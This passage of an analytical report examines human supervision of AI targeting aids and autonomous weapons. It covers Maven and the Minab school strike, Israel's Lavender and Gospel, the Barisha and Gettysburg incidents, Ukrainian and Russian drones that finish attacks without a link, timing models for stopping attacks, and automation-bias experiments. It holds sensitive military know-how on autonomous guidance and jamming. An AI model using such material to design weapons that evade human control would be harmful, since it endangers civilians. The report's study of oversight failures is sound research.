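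AI could therefore have contributed to the strike even if it did not pick the school. If staff believed that Maven would flag old records, they had less reason to check the dates themselves, and failing to check would be an omission error. The error would be odd because the underlying databases did carry warnings. Either the warnings did not reach the people who relied on Maven, or those people saw them and assumed that someone else had dealt with them. How to fix the system would depend heavily on which of these happened, and only the unpublished inquiry is likely to settle that.

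Albergotti is probably right that AI could have found the school. Some targeting experts now propose automatically comparing the target list with public maps, which might have done the same for every target in the country. But such a tool helps only if a person investigates what it finds. The commanders at Minab had already passed over one set of automatic warnings, so a second set would not obviously help unless it were much more selective.

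Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. By his account, the shortage of skilled reviewers began long before the AI and the staff cuts.

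### How many died, and what has the Pentagon published?

Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180. Human Rights Watch (2026) traces one common figure, at least 175, to Iranian authorities. A letter from senators to Hegseth uses the same figure (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Human Rights Watch also points out that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

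| Origin of the figure | Children | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by AP | Not given | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by Cohen | 168 | 182 (with 14 adults) |
| Iranian authorities, as quoted by Human Rights Watch | Not given | At least 175 |
| Office of Senator Schiff | About 120 | At least 175 |
| Airwars, as quoted by AP | 123 identified by name | 157 identified by name, at most 168 |

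The main disagreement is whether 168 is the total number of deaths or the number of children killed. The total is more plausible. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, spent months matching names and found 123 children and 34 adults, including 26 of the school's staff and five parents who had each lost at least one child. Its range allows for at most 11 unidentified victims, which is inconsistent with 168 children. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children and then added the teachers again. The best-supported figures are therefore 157 to 168 deaths, at least 123 of them children.

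The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026. A general from outside Central Command submitted a version in April, and the head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. President Trump conceded in July that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

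The delay also affects supervision directly. US forces normally assess a strike in three stages. Central Command had the first two assessments within a week, and they indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years.

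Officers were still approving strikes on Iran from the same databases during the months of the inquiry. They had one very clear example of a wrong approval but, if Cohen's sources are right, most of them could not study it. In the aircraft experiment with the West Point cadets, by contrast, participants learned after every practice round whether they had been right. There may be good reasons to keep witness statements private during an inquiry.

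### One target every 86 seconds

According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This figure measures only how fast targets came out of the process, though people sometimes treat it as the time a reviewer had for each one.

Maven suggested these targets, but US forces did not necessarily strike them all that day. Many targets in the opening strikes also came from lists that staff had prepared in advance. Office of Senator Kaine (2026), another letter to Hegseth, refers to "preselected lists of targets" and says the school was on the lists of verified targets. A target struck on the first day might have had hours of review spread over ten years. Reviewers also work in parallel, so the number needed at any moment is the number of targets per hour multiplied by the hours spent on each. For 1,000 targets in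 24 hours, this gives the following.

| Time spent on each target | Reviewers working at any moment |
| --- | --- |
| 86 seconds | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 21 |
| 2 hours | 83 |

Reviewing each target for half an hour would require 21 people at a time, or 63 across three eight-hour shifts. That is a plausible number for a headquarters running a major air war, so the tempo alone does not show that review was superficial.

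The number of targets per day matters more for any step that can't be divided among several people. If one officer had to approve all 1,000 targets in one day, working without a break, the average could not exceed 86 seconds per target. If ten officers shared the approvals, the average could be as long as 14 minutes. The number of officers who approved targets for the first day, and how long they had, are not public, so outsiders can't calculate how long a commander spent on the school.

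The main problem at Minab was probably incomplete information rather than a lack of time. Staff had reviewed the building more than once over the years, and each review that consulted the same entry had the same gap. Even a brief check of a map of local businesses would have been more useful than a much longer search of MIDB.

A higher tempo also leads to more wrongful attacks, regardless of how long reviewers spend on each target. Suppose that one target in 1,000 is wrong and gets through review, whatever the size of the list. A campaign against 100 targets would then have about a 10% chance of including such an error, while a campaign against 3,000 would include about three on average. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by The Decoder, reported that over 3,000 targets were hit in the first days of the war. Software that makes target lists longer must therefore also make them more accurate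 to keep the number of wrongful attacks the same.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published two investigations by Yuval Abraham into decision-support systems that the Israeli army used in Gaza. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, marked people by scoring Gaza residents on how closely their data resembled those of known militants.

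The Lavender investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. After the army checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% were marked correctly, it let officers treat the output much like an order. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to make sure the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

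If these figures are accurate, the review could catch very few errors. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking each person's sex would catch the women among them but miss every man. Spending 20 seconds on all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. That is very little time for decisions about so many lives, although the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, and officers may not have reviewed every name.

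The 20-second figure is also one officer's description of their own work, not an average. Others may have taken longer, especially over senior commanders. Unlike the 86 seconds in Iran, it refers to the time a person spent on a review, so adding reviewers would not have made that review more thorough.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

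Later reporting cast doubt on the first part of that denial. Also in April 2024, The Guardian described a talk that the head of data science and AI in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had given at Tel Aviv University the year before. The officer said the unit had started from known members of a group, used machine learning to find people who resembled them, and used the results to look for Hamas commanders during the fighting of May 2021. This amounts to predicting who belongs to an armed group. The officer also insisted that people made the decisions, which supports the other part of the army's reply. The talk predates the war that began in October 2023, so it is not evidence of how carefully officers reviewed Lavender's names.

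Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the software. A ranked list of people can be a "database" in the army's sense and still lead an officer to approve whoever is at the top. The more important question is how well the officers' review worked. Figures on how many of the marked names officers rejected, and how many of the rest turned out to be wrong, would settle it, but the army has not published them.

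The Gospel, the Israeli military's targeting software, raises a problem of volume more than speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software had produced 100 in a single day. One target every 14 minutes is slow enough for a team to examine each one properly, but giving each the week of analysis it used to get would take hundreds of times as much labor. The army either greatly expanded its reviewing staff, had the software do much of the checking, or gave each target less scrutiny than before.

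### The vehicle that people had missed

US forces used Maven long before the war with Iran. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) traces its early use in Syria, Iraq and Somalia. Project Maven began with computer vision programs that US forces trained on drone video to detect people and vehicles. The Maven Smart System grew out of this project. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

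In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 meters away, a 35-year-old man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends, and he lost his right arm. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

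As far as outsiders can tell, the software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha. But the commander needed to know who was in it, and this kind of computer vision does not identify occupants. Barisha would have counted as a success in a hit rate for detecting vehicles, even though the detection led to an attack on three men who, by Barakat's account, were farm laborers.

The case also adds to the experiments on highlighting, in which a marked target drew attention away from unmarked ones. Maven drew attention to something that nobody would otherwise have had to judge. Without the detection, the men might have driven home unnoticed, but a vehicle carrying fighters toward the raid would also have gone unnoticed, and the commander was responsible for the soldiers at the compound. With better detection, the supervisor has more decisions to make, and some of them will come when there is little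 time to make them well.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he was a civilian victim. After the US broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The public therefore doesn't know what the commander saw on the screen, whether anyone tried to find out who was in the vehicle, or how long the decision took.

### Did civilian harm rise after Maven reached Somalia?

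Single strikes can't show whether a system does more good than harm. Shabibi tries to look at a whole campaign by examining civilian harm from US operations in Somalia around the time Maven arrived there. According to Manson, US forces introduced it at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi finds that harm increased afterward and sees no evidence that Maven reduced it.

The increase in civilian harm after Maven arrived in Somalia is a fair challenge to anyone who says that AI has already made US strikes safer for civilians, since they could have cited a decrease as evidence. But it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from the many other changes in Somalia over the same period. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of the country. Colin Carroll,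 who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts of the time. Looser rules and weaker oversight could each increase civilian harm without AI.

The number of strikes matters as well. Suppose US forces kill 10 civilians in 20 strikes before a new system arrives and 24 civilians in 60 strikes afterward (invented figures). Deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The system might have made each strike safer, or the later strikes might have hit less populated areas. The system might also have made the extra strikes possible by finding more targets, in which case deaths per strike alone would not capture all of its effect.

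A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that did not. Researchers outside the military cannot do this because the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified. If only a third of the later strikes used Maven, the before-and-after comparison would mix them with twice as many that did not, which could hide a real effect in either direction. The military's records might also show how often a supervisor looked at one of Maven's detections and decided against an attack. Outside investigators cannot learn this from casualty counts, because a prevented strike causes no casualties.

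## Is there time to stop an attack once a fault is noticed?

Noticing a fault prevents an attack only if enough time remains to act on it. Counting from the moment the fault begins, an intervention succeeds if

detection time + diagnosis time + decision time + command time ≤ time left before harm

Detection time ends when the supervisor notices that something is wrong. It can be seconds with a good alert or minutes without one, and a wrong entry on a target list may go unnoticed for years. Diagnosis time is how long the supervisor takes to work out what the fault is and whether it affects the attack. It grows when several causes look alike on the screen, as a broken sensor and a hacked one can. Decision time grows when the person who noticed the fault has to convince someone else, as the screeners in Florida did during the Uruzgan operation. Command time is how long the order takes to reach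 the weapon and take effect, including link delay, any wait for a free radio channel and the seconds the weapon needs to turn away.

The deadline for stopping an attack is the last moment at which a command still works, which usually comes before impact. For example, a drone in its final dive may be too low to pull up.

### A drone at 30 meters a second

Suppose a drone strays from its route toward the wrong target at 30 meters a second. It will have flown 5.4 kilometers if the supervisor notices after 3 minutes, but 150 meters if an alert reveals the deviation after 5 seconds. The table adds invented times for the other steps. The command time of 4 seconds allows 2 for link delay and 2 for the drone to respond.

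| | No alert | Alert | Alert, and the supervisor pauses the drone first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 180 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Diagnosis | 60 s | 60 s | 0 s (done later) |
| Decision | 30 s | 30 s | 5 s |
| Command | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total | 274 s | 99 s | 14 s |
| Distance flown | 8.2 km | 3.0 km | 420 m |

If the wrong target is 3.5 kilometers away, the drone reaches it in just under two minutes. The supervisor with an alert stops the attack with about 18 seconds to spare, but the supervisor without one is far too late.

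With the alert, detection takes only 5 of the 99 seconds, so a faster alert would save at most 5 seconds. Changing the order of the steps would help much more. A supervisor who sends the drone into a holding circle at the first sign of trouble can diagnose the fault while the drone circles. Diagnosis can be slow, and a drone that kept flying toward its target at this speed would cover 9 kilometers in five minutes.

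Meeting the condition on average is not enough either. Suppose the other steps leave the supervisor 60 seconds to notice a fault, and noticing takes 60 seconds on average. If the chance of noticing is the same in every second, the supervisor will notice in time in only 63% of cases (1 − 1/*e*).

### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two interceptors at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser carried Aegis, the same family of combat system as the Vincennes, and its captain decided to shoot. The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those Yemen's Houthi rebels had been firing at the carrier's group. Both aviators in that jet ejected before the interceptor destroyed it.

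After USS Gettysburg fired on a Navy F/A-18, a lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on the supposed missile within about a minute, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). But the Navy's inquiry found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship fired at the second jet about a minute after the first, so an order within seconds of the radio call might have prevented the second launch.

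The Washington Times (2025) reports that the problem was hard to diagnose because the ship's friend-or-foe equipment was malfunctioning and the operators who had just come on shift did not know it. There was also less time to decide. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. In the Navy, this term means speaking up firmly when you think a colleague is making a mistake.

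The second interceptor missed, but it is unclear whether anyone stopped it. The Washington Times writes that it "deactivated before impact". Shortly after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was examining whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The pilot saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. From a cockpit, a missile that someone had switched off might look much like one that had failed to catch up.

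### What can people still stop?

| Situation | What they can stop | Who can do it | Until when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target still on a list | The whole attack | The officer who approves it, after an objection from any reviewer | The weapon's release |
| Loitering weapon with a working link | The attack on a particular target | The operator | The final dive, or later if the design allows |
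| Cruise missile that accepts new orders in flight | The attack on the original target | Controllers at a headquarters | The last point at which the missile can turn away |
| Weapon with a jammed link | Nothing, by remote command | Nobody, unless the link returns | The loss of the link |

With a target on a list, almost all the difficulty lies in detection. Deleting an entry takes seconds, and reviewers often have days.

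A loitering weapon circles until a person or its own software picks a target. The operator has time to think while it circles, but little once it dives. If the dive begins 600 meters from the target at 30 meters a second, the operator has at most 20 seconds to stop it. In some designs, the operator's chance to intervene ends even earlier. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes a Ukrainian system for intercepting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator selects a Shahed on a display and gives the strike command, and the interceptor then finds and hits it without further input. However, a system that needs no further input may still accept it. On at least one other Ukrainian interceptor, the pilot can adjust the thrust or detonate the drone by remote control during its automatic approach.

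Some missiles can be redirected after launch. The Tomahawk Block IV, a cruise missile that entered US service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page by the US Navy command that buys the missile, controllers can switch it in flight to any of 15 preset alternative targets or to new coordinates, or have it loiter. The newer Block V can also accept new targets in flight. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test in which a Tomahawk photographed the ground, sent the picture to fleet headquarters and circled while awaiting instructions.

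At an assumed speed of 240 meters a second, a Tomahawk missile takes about 70 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometers. That is ample time for a warning if someone notices the fault. It is not public whether anyone could have redirected the Tomahawks that hit the school compound in Minab, but controllers who relied on the same outdated record would have had no reason to try. They would also have needed somewhere safe to send a missile with a live warhead.

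Interceptors give people much less time. A Patriot operator can abort one in flight, but the flight may last only seconds.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Jamming, which blocks a drone's radio link with noise, has pushed both sides in Ukraine toward weapons that need no link at the end of their flight. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away without automatic guidance. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use of such guidance to 2025 for small attack drones and 2026 for medium-range ones. By July 2026, RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, had judged that Russian jammers had failed to keep up.

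*Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, from Euromaidan Press, describes footage of an attack in which the pilot's link to the drone drops several times. At 56 seconds, the pilot's screen shows that the drone is waiting for target confirmation. Six seconds later, the drone has locked on and the message reads "Attacking". From then on, it flies without the pilot's input. A person has chosen the target, but if the software locks onto the wrong vehicle or a bystander walks up, the pilot may have no way to call the drone off, so all checking has to happen before confirmation.

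CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Ukraine's defense ministry says the country's long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

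Some weapons now choose the target after human control has ended, which makes them autonomous weapon systems. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras and small computers but no antennas. An operator apparently programmed each one to fly to a place such as a gas station, where its software picked the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story, but the missing antennas are hard to explain otherwise. Reporters also photographed the computers inside two similar drones, though not the one that killed the three people.

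A claim about a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in 2024 is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces it to one drone developer, who said that ten drones cut their own link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

A drone without an antenna cannot receive commands, so nobody can correct a fault that begins or comes to light after launch. Russia's V2U, another drone that attacks without human intervention, can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometers an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. A supervisor who discovered a bad target file one minute into an hour-long flight could do nothing in the remaining 59 minutes except perhaps warn people in the drone's path.

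### Approval, veto and lost links

The supervisor can take as long as needed before approving under management by consent, but must complete every step within the veto period under management by exception. The 99-second sequence in the example above would not fit into the 30 seconds that Cummings and Mitchell allowed in their drone simulation, but there would be time to pause first.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend requiring the operator's consent except when almost no time remains, because it keeps the operator engaged. They also want automation to show when it is having trouble. In their example, an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller raises its engine power to hold its speed. The boat stays on schedule, so the supervisor sees nothing wrong until the engine reaches its limit. Displaying the rising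 power would let the supervisor detect the fault while there was still time to act. This is a design proposal that they did not support with an experiment, but the reasoning fits the time condition well.

Designers also have to decide in advance what a weapon does when its link fails. It can return, circle, crash somewhere harmless, continue to the target a person chose, or look for a new one. Under the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's rules on autonomy, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost contact could attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected.

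The enemy can often choose when the link fails by jamming it. If a drone turns back whenever it loses contact, the enemy can protect any target with a cheap jammer, but if it continues, the supervisor can no longer stop the attack, perhaps just as a fault appears. One compromise would be for the drone's approval to expire a set time after the link fails. With a limit of 15 seconds, a drone flying at 30 meters a second could finish the last 450 meters but would have to break off from anything farther away. The right limit would depend on how quickly the scene could change, so it should be shorter for a truck on a busy street than for a tank in an empty field.

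An automatic pause gives supervisors more time because no one has to suspect a fault first. Software could hold an attack when a drone's reported position doesn't match its camera image or a target record is past its age limit. A drone can circle during the pause if it has enough fuel, but an interceptor usually cannot. If nearly all pauses turned out to be false alarms, supervisors would learn to click through them.

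### Limits that work without a supervisor

Commanders can also limit the harm from a fault that nobody catches by restricting where a weapon may attack, for how long and how many times. If a faulty autonomous weapon system attacks a wrong target every 2 minutes, and its supervisor needs 10 minutes to notice and stop it, it will make about five wrong attacks. Requiring fresh approval after every two attacks would reduce that to two. A 10-minute limit on flight time would keep a drone flying at 30 meters a second within 18 kilometers of its launch point, even with no communications link.

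These limits are only as reliable as the measurements they depend on. A false position from satellite navigation could defeat an area limit. Ukraine's long-range drones can also find their position by comparing roads and rivers in their camera view with stored satellite images, and a second position like this would make the limit harder to defeat. Clocks and counters are simpler to protect.

Limits on the area and number of attacks do not ensure the right choice of target, even when they work perfectly. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia seems to have attacked roughly where its operator sent it, and it could explode only once, so such limits would not have prevented those deaths. They are most useful when the permitted area contains few or no civilians, as on a stretch of open sea.

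### When delay kills

The military case for speed is strongest in air defense. Suppose a ship detects a missile 30 kilometers away. At 300 meters a second, the missile arrives in 100 seconds. A hypersonic missile at 1,700 meters a second arrives in about 18 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile. A crew that must diagnose and approve every shot may be killed before it finishes. The threat is real, since Houthi forces tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in the 14 months before the Gettysburg incident.

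A further check may stop a wrong attack, but the delay may let a real threat strike. Let *p* be the chance that the target is wrong, *h* the chance that the check catches a wrong target, *W* the deaths from a wrong attack, *q* the chance that a real threat strikes because of the delay, and *D* the deaths if it does. Counting only these deaths, the check saves lives on balance if *phW* > (1 − *p*)*qD*. The cases below use invented numbers, with *h* = 0.5.

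| | *p* | *W* | *q* | *D* | Expected deaths the check prevents | Expected deaths the delay causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse on a target list | 1% | 50 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Unknown track seconds from a ship | 10% | 2 | 50% | 30 | 0.1 | 13.5 |
| Unknown track minutes away, with friendly jets returning | 90% | 2 | 1% | 30 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

The same crew should fire at once in the second case but check first in the third, so the right choice varies even within air defense. In the second case, it also depends on who might be in the aircraft. If it could be an airliner with 290 people aboard, checking would prevent 14.5 expected deaths and become marginally worthwhile.

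The argument that strikes must be fast is very weak for fixed sites such as the school in Minab and the naval base beside it. It is stronger for a mobile launcher preparing to fire, because waiting may lead to deaths elsewhere.

Jamming is a separate justification from speed, though people often confuse the two. The Ukrainian pilot with the distant tank had time to choose a target but lacked a link good enough to hit it. That is a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but it does not justify letting the drone choose a new one. A military that wants to attack deep behind a jammed front would correctly object that nobody can choose a moving target there in advance. Keeping the choice with a person means forgoing such attacks, which is a real military disadvantage.

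Faster attacks can also create the time pressure that seems to justify them. Small Wars Journal warns that if one side deploys swarms that attack without approval, its opponents will automate their defenses, leaving both sides less time to de-escalate. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). Commanders attacking a list of buildings can respond by approving fewer targets a day, but a ship's crew with a missile 18 seconds away does not have that option.

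## Do training, testing and rules make supervisors better at catching faults?

Training people on software that sometimes fails can make them much better at catching the same kind of failure later. In experiments, just telling people to check the software did little or nothing, and most rules on human oversight are closer to that instruction than to the training. Nearly all the experiments tested students on simulators unrelated to weapons.

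### Practice with software that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to repair it. The students could check the aid's diagnosis against the system's readings, but they had to click to see each one, and it disappeared after ten seconds.

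The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told the students afterward how well they had detected faults. For the other half, it worked perfectly during training. In the test, the aid handled 11 of the 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

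| | Students who were only warned | Students who had also experienced missing alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were very small, so 80% probably means eight people out of ten. But the difference is large, and the second row helps explain it. After one real failure, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others. Training had taught the other group that lesson in advance. In a targeting unit, a supervisor who has to learn it on the job may do so through a wrongful attack.

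The training didn't make students less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which the aid's faults during training were wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. So a supervisor who has practiced on wrong labels may be no better at noticing a target the software failed to flag. Trainers would have to include each kind of fault separately, and they can't include faults nobody has anticipated.

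About one in five of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The rest had checked too little. Over the first nine faults, the students who later missed the wrong diagnosis had looked at 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught it. A military could therefore identify some weak checkers by logging which evidence they open, but the log would not identify those who look at everything and approve anyway.

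It isn't clear how long the effects of such training last, because the test came straight after it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found, encouragingly, that experiencing an aid's failures affects people more strongly than experiencing its successes. But a supervisor of a good targeting system may see thousands of successes between failures, so I expect the effect to fade without refresher training.

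### Telling people to check

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared several cheaper remedies. The participants were 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on a simple flight simulation. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

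| What the researchers told students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make two kinds of error with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the third group, which was taught about omission and commission errors, did significantly better. Explaining these errors takes a few minutes, so it is probably worth doing. But even this group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

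Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did adding a second person, which is more surprising because militaries rely heavily on second reviewers. However, the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the first could press the buttons. A reviewer whose only job is to find faults, and who has the authority to stop an attack, might do better.

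The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. This fits the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the right kind of training still cut the share of students who missed the first silent failure from 80% to 18%.

Military evidence on training is thin. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but they were not randomly assigned to their training. There seems to be no published trial comparing the hit rates of soldiers trained on a targeting system with planted failures and soldiers trained on one that always worked.

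### Making people answer for their decisions

Another approach is to make people accountable, so that they expect to justify their decisions to someone else. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found a similar effect when they made students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

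*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment closer to targeting, in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. Accountability therefore seems to have helped when the aid was often wrong, but the result doesn't show that it would help when an aid is wrong once in a thousand times.

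The results for professionals are less favorable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline-type pilots in flight scenarios with automation failures. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Professional pilots already know that they answer for their mistakes, so the experiment may have added little to their sense of accountability. The same could be true of officers who approve attacks.

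Supervision also depends on what a military holds officers accountable for. If it investigates every wrongful attack but never reviews the sound targets that officers rejected, it gives them a reason to reject more recommendations, whether sound or wrong. They would then catch more faults without getting better at telling wrong recommendations from sound ones.

### Planting errors in the review queue

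Training and accountability are hard to evaluate if nobody knows how many faults a unit misses. Planting known errors among ordinary recommendations would let the unit measure how many it misses.

Skitka's first experiment shows why a unit's overall accuracy can't replace such a test. Of 80 students, the half with an automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the half without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The researchers could see that the aid made its own failures much harder to catch only because they knew which six events to examine.

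Asking supervisors how much they trust the software would not be enough either. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

Staff from outside a targeting unit could test its reviewers by taking a real recommendation and changing one thing, such as swapping the current photograph for an old one or moving the coordinates to a similar building. They would place it in the queue without telling the reviewers and record what happens. A separate control would block the planted case from going further, and the reviewer would then learn whether they caught it.

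If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their estimated hit rate is 70%, give or take about 9 percentage points. If they catch 7 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so one short exercise provides very little information. Results should also be reported separately for each kind of fault, because a unit that catches every misplaced coordinate and no outdated records could have the same average as one that catches half of both.

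The hit rate also helps estimate how many real faults got through. Suppose the same reviewers found 14 real faults during the test. At a hit rate of 70%, there were probably about 20 in total, and the reviewers approved the other six. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate of missed faults will be too low.

The testers also need some recommendations that they have independently confirmed as sound. Otherwise a unit could score 100% by rejecting everything.

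Planting errors to test supervisors can also change how many faults they catch. In the earlier model of rare faults, a supervisor trying to make as few mistakes as possible catches 10% of faults when 1% of recommendations are faulty. If testers plant enough errors to raise the share to 2%, the same supervisor should catch about 17%. The test would overstate the unit's usual performance, but if the planting continued permanently, the supervisor should also catch more of the real faults. Airport security software uses this idea by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, which both tests the screeners and keeps them looking.

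Planting errors is much more dangerous with weapons, because a planted target that gets past the safeguards could lead to a real attack. Replaying old recommendations in an exercise is safer, though reviewers who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder. Planting errors in a live queue might be acceptable for fixed targets with days between approval and attack. It would be reckless in missile defense, where crews should practice on simulated tracks with the launchers disconnected.

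No military appears to have published how often its supervisors catch errors planted in a working targeting queue. Some may run such tests in secret. In the US Army's operational tests of Patriot after 2003, crews repeated old mistakes, so realistic testing can expose the problem. But without figures for each kind of fault, outsiders can't tell whether later training helped.

### What do the rules ask for?

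Rules could require a person to be present, to be trained, or to demonstrate an ability to catch faults. Most require some mixture of the first two.

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that the directive's definition implies that an operator activates the weapon. People could therefore exercise all their judgment before activation, without watching the weapon afterwards. The directive also requires training for operators and realistic testing of weapons, but it sets no minimum share of faults that supervisors must catch.

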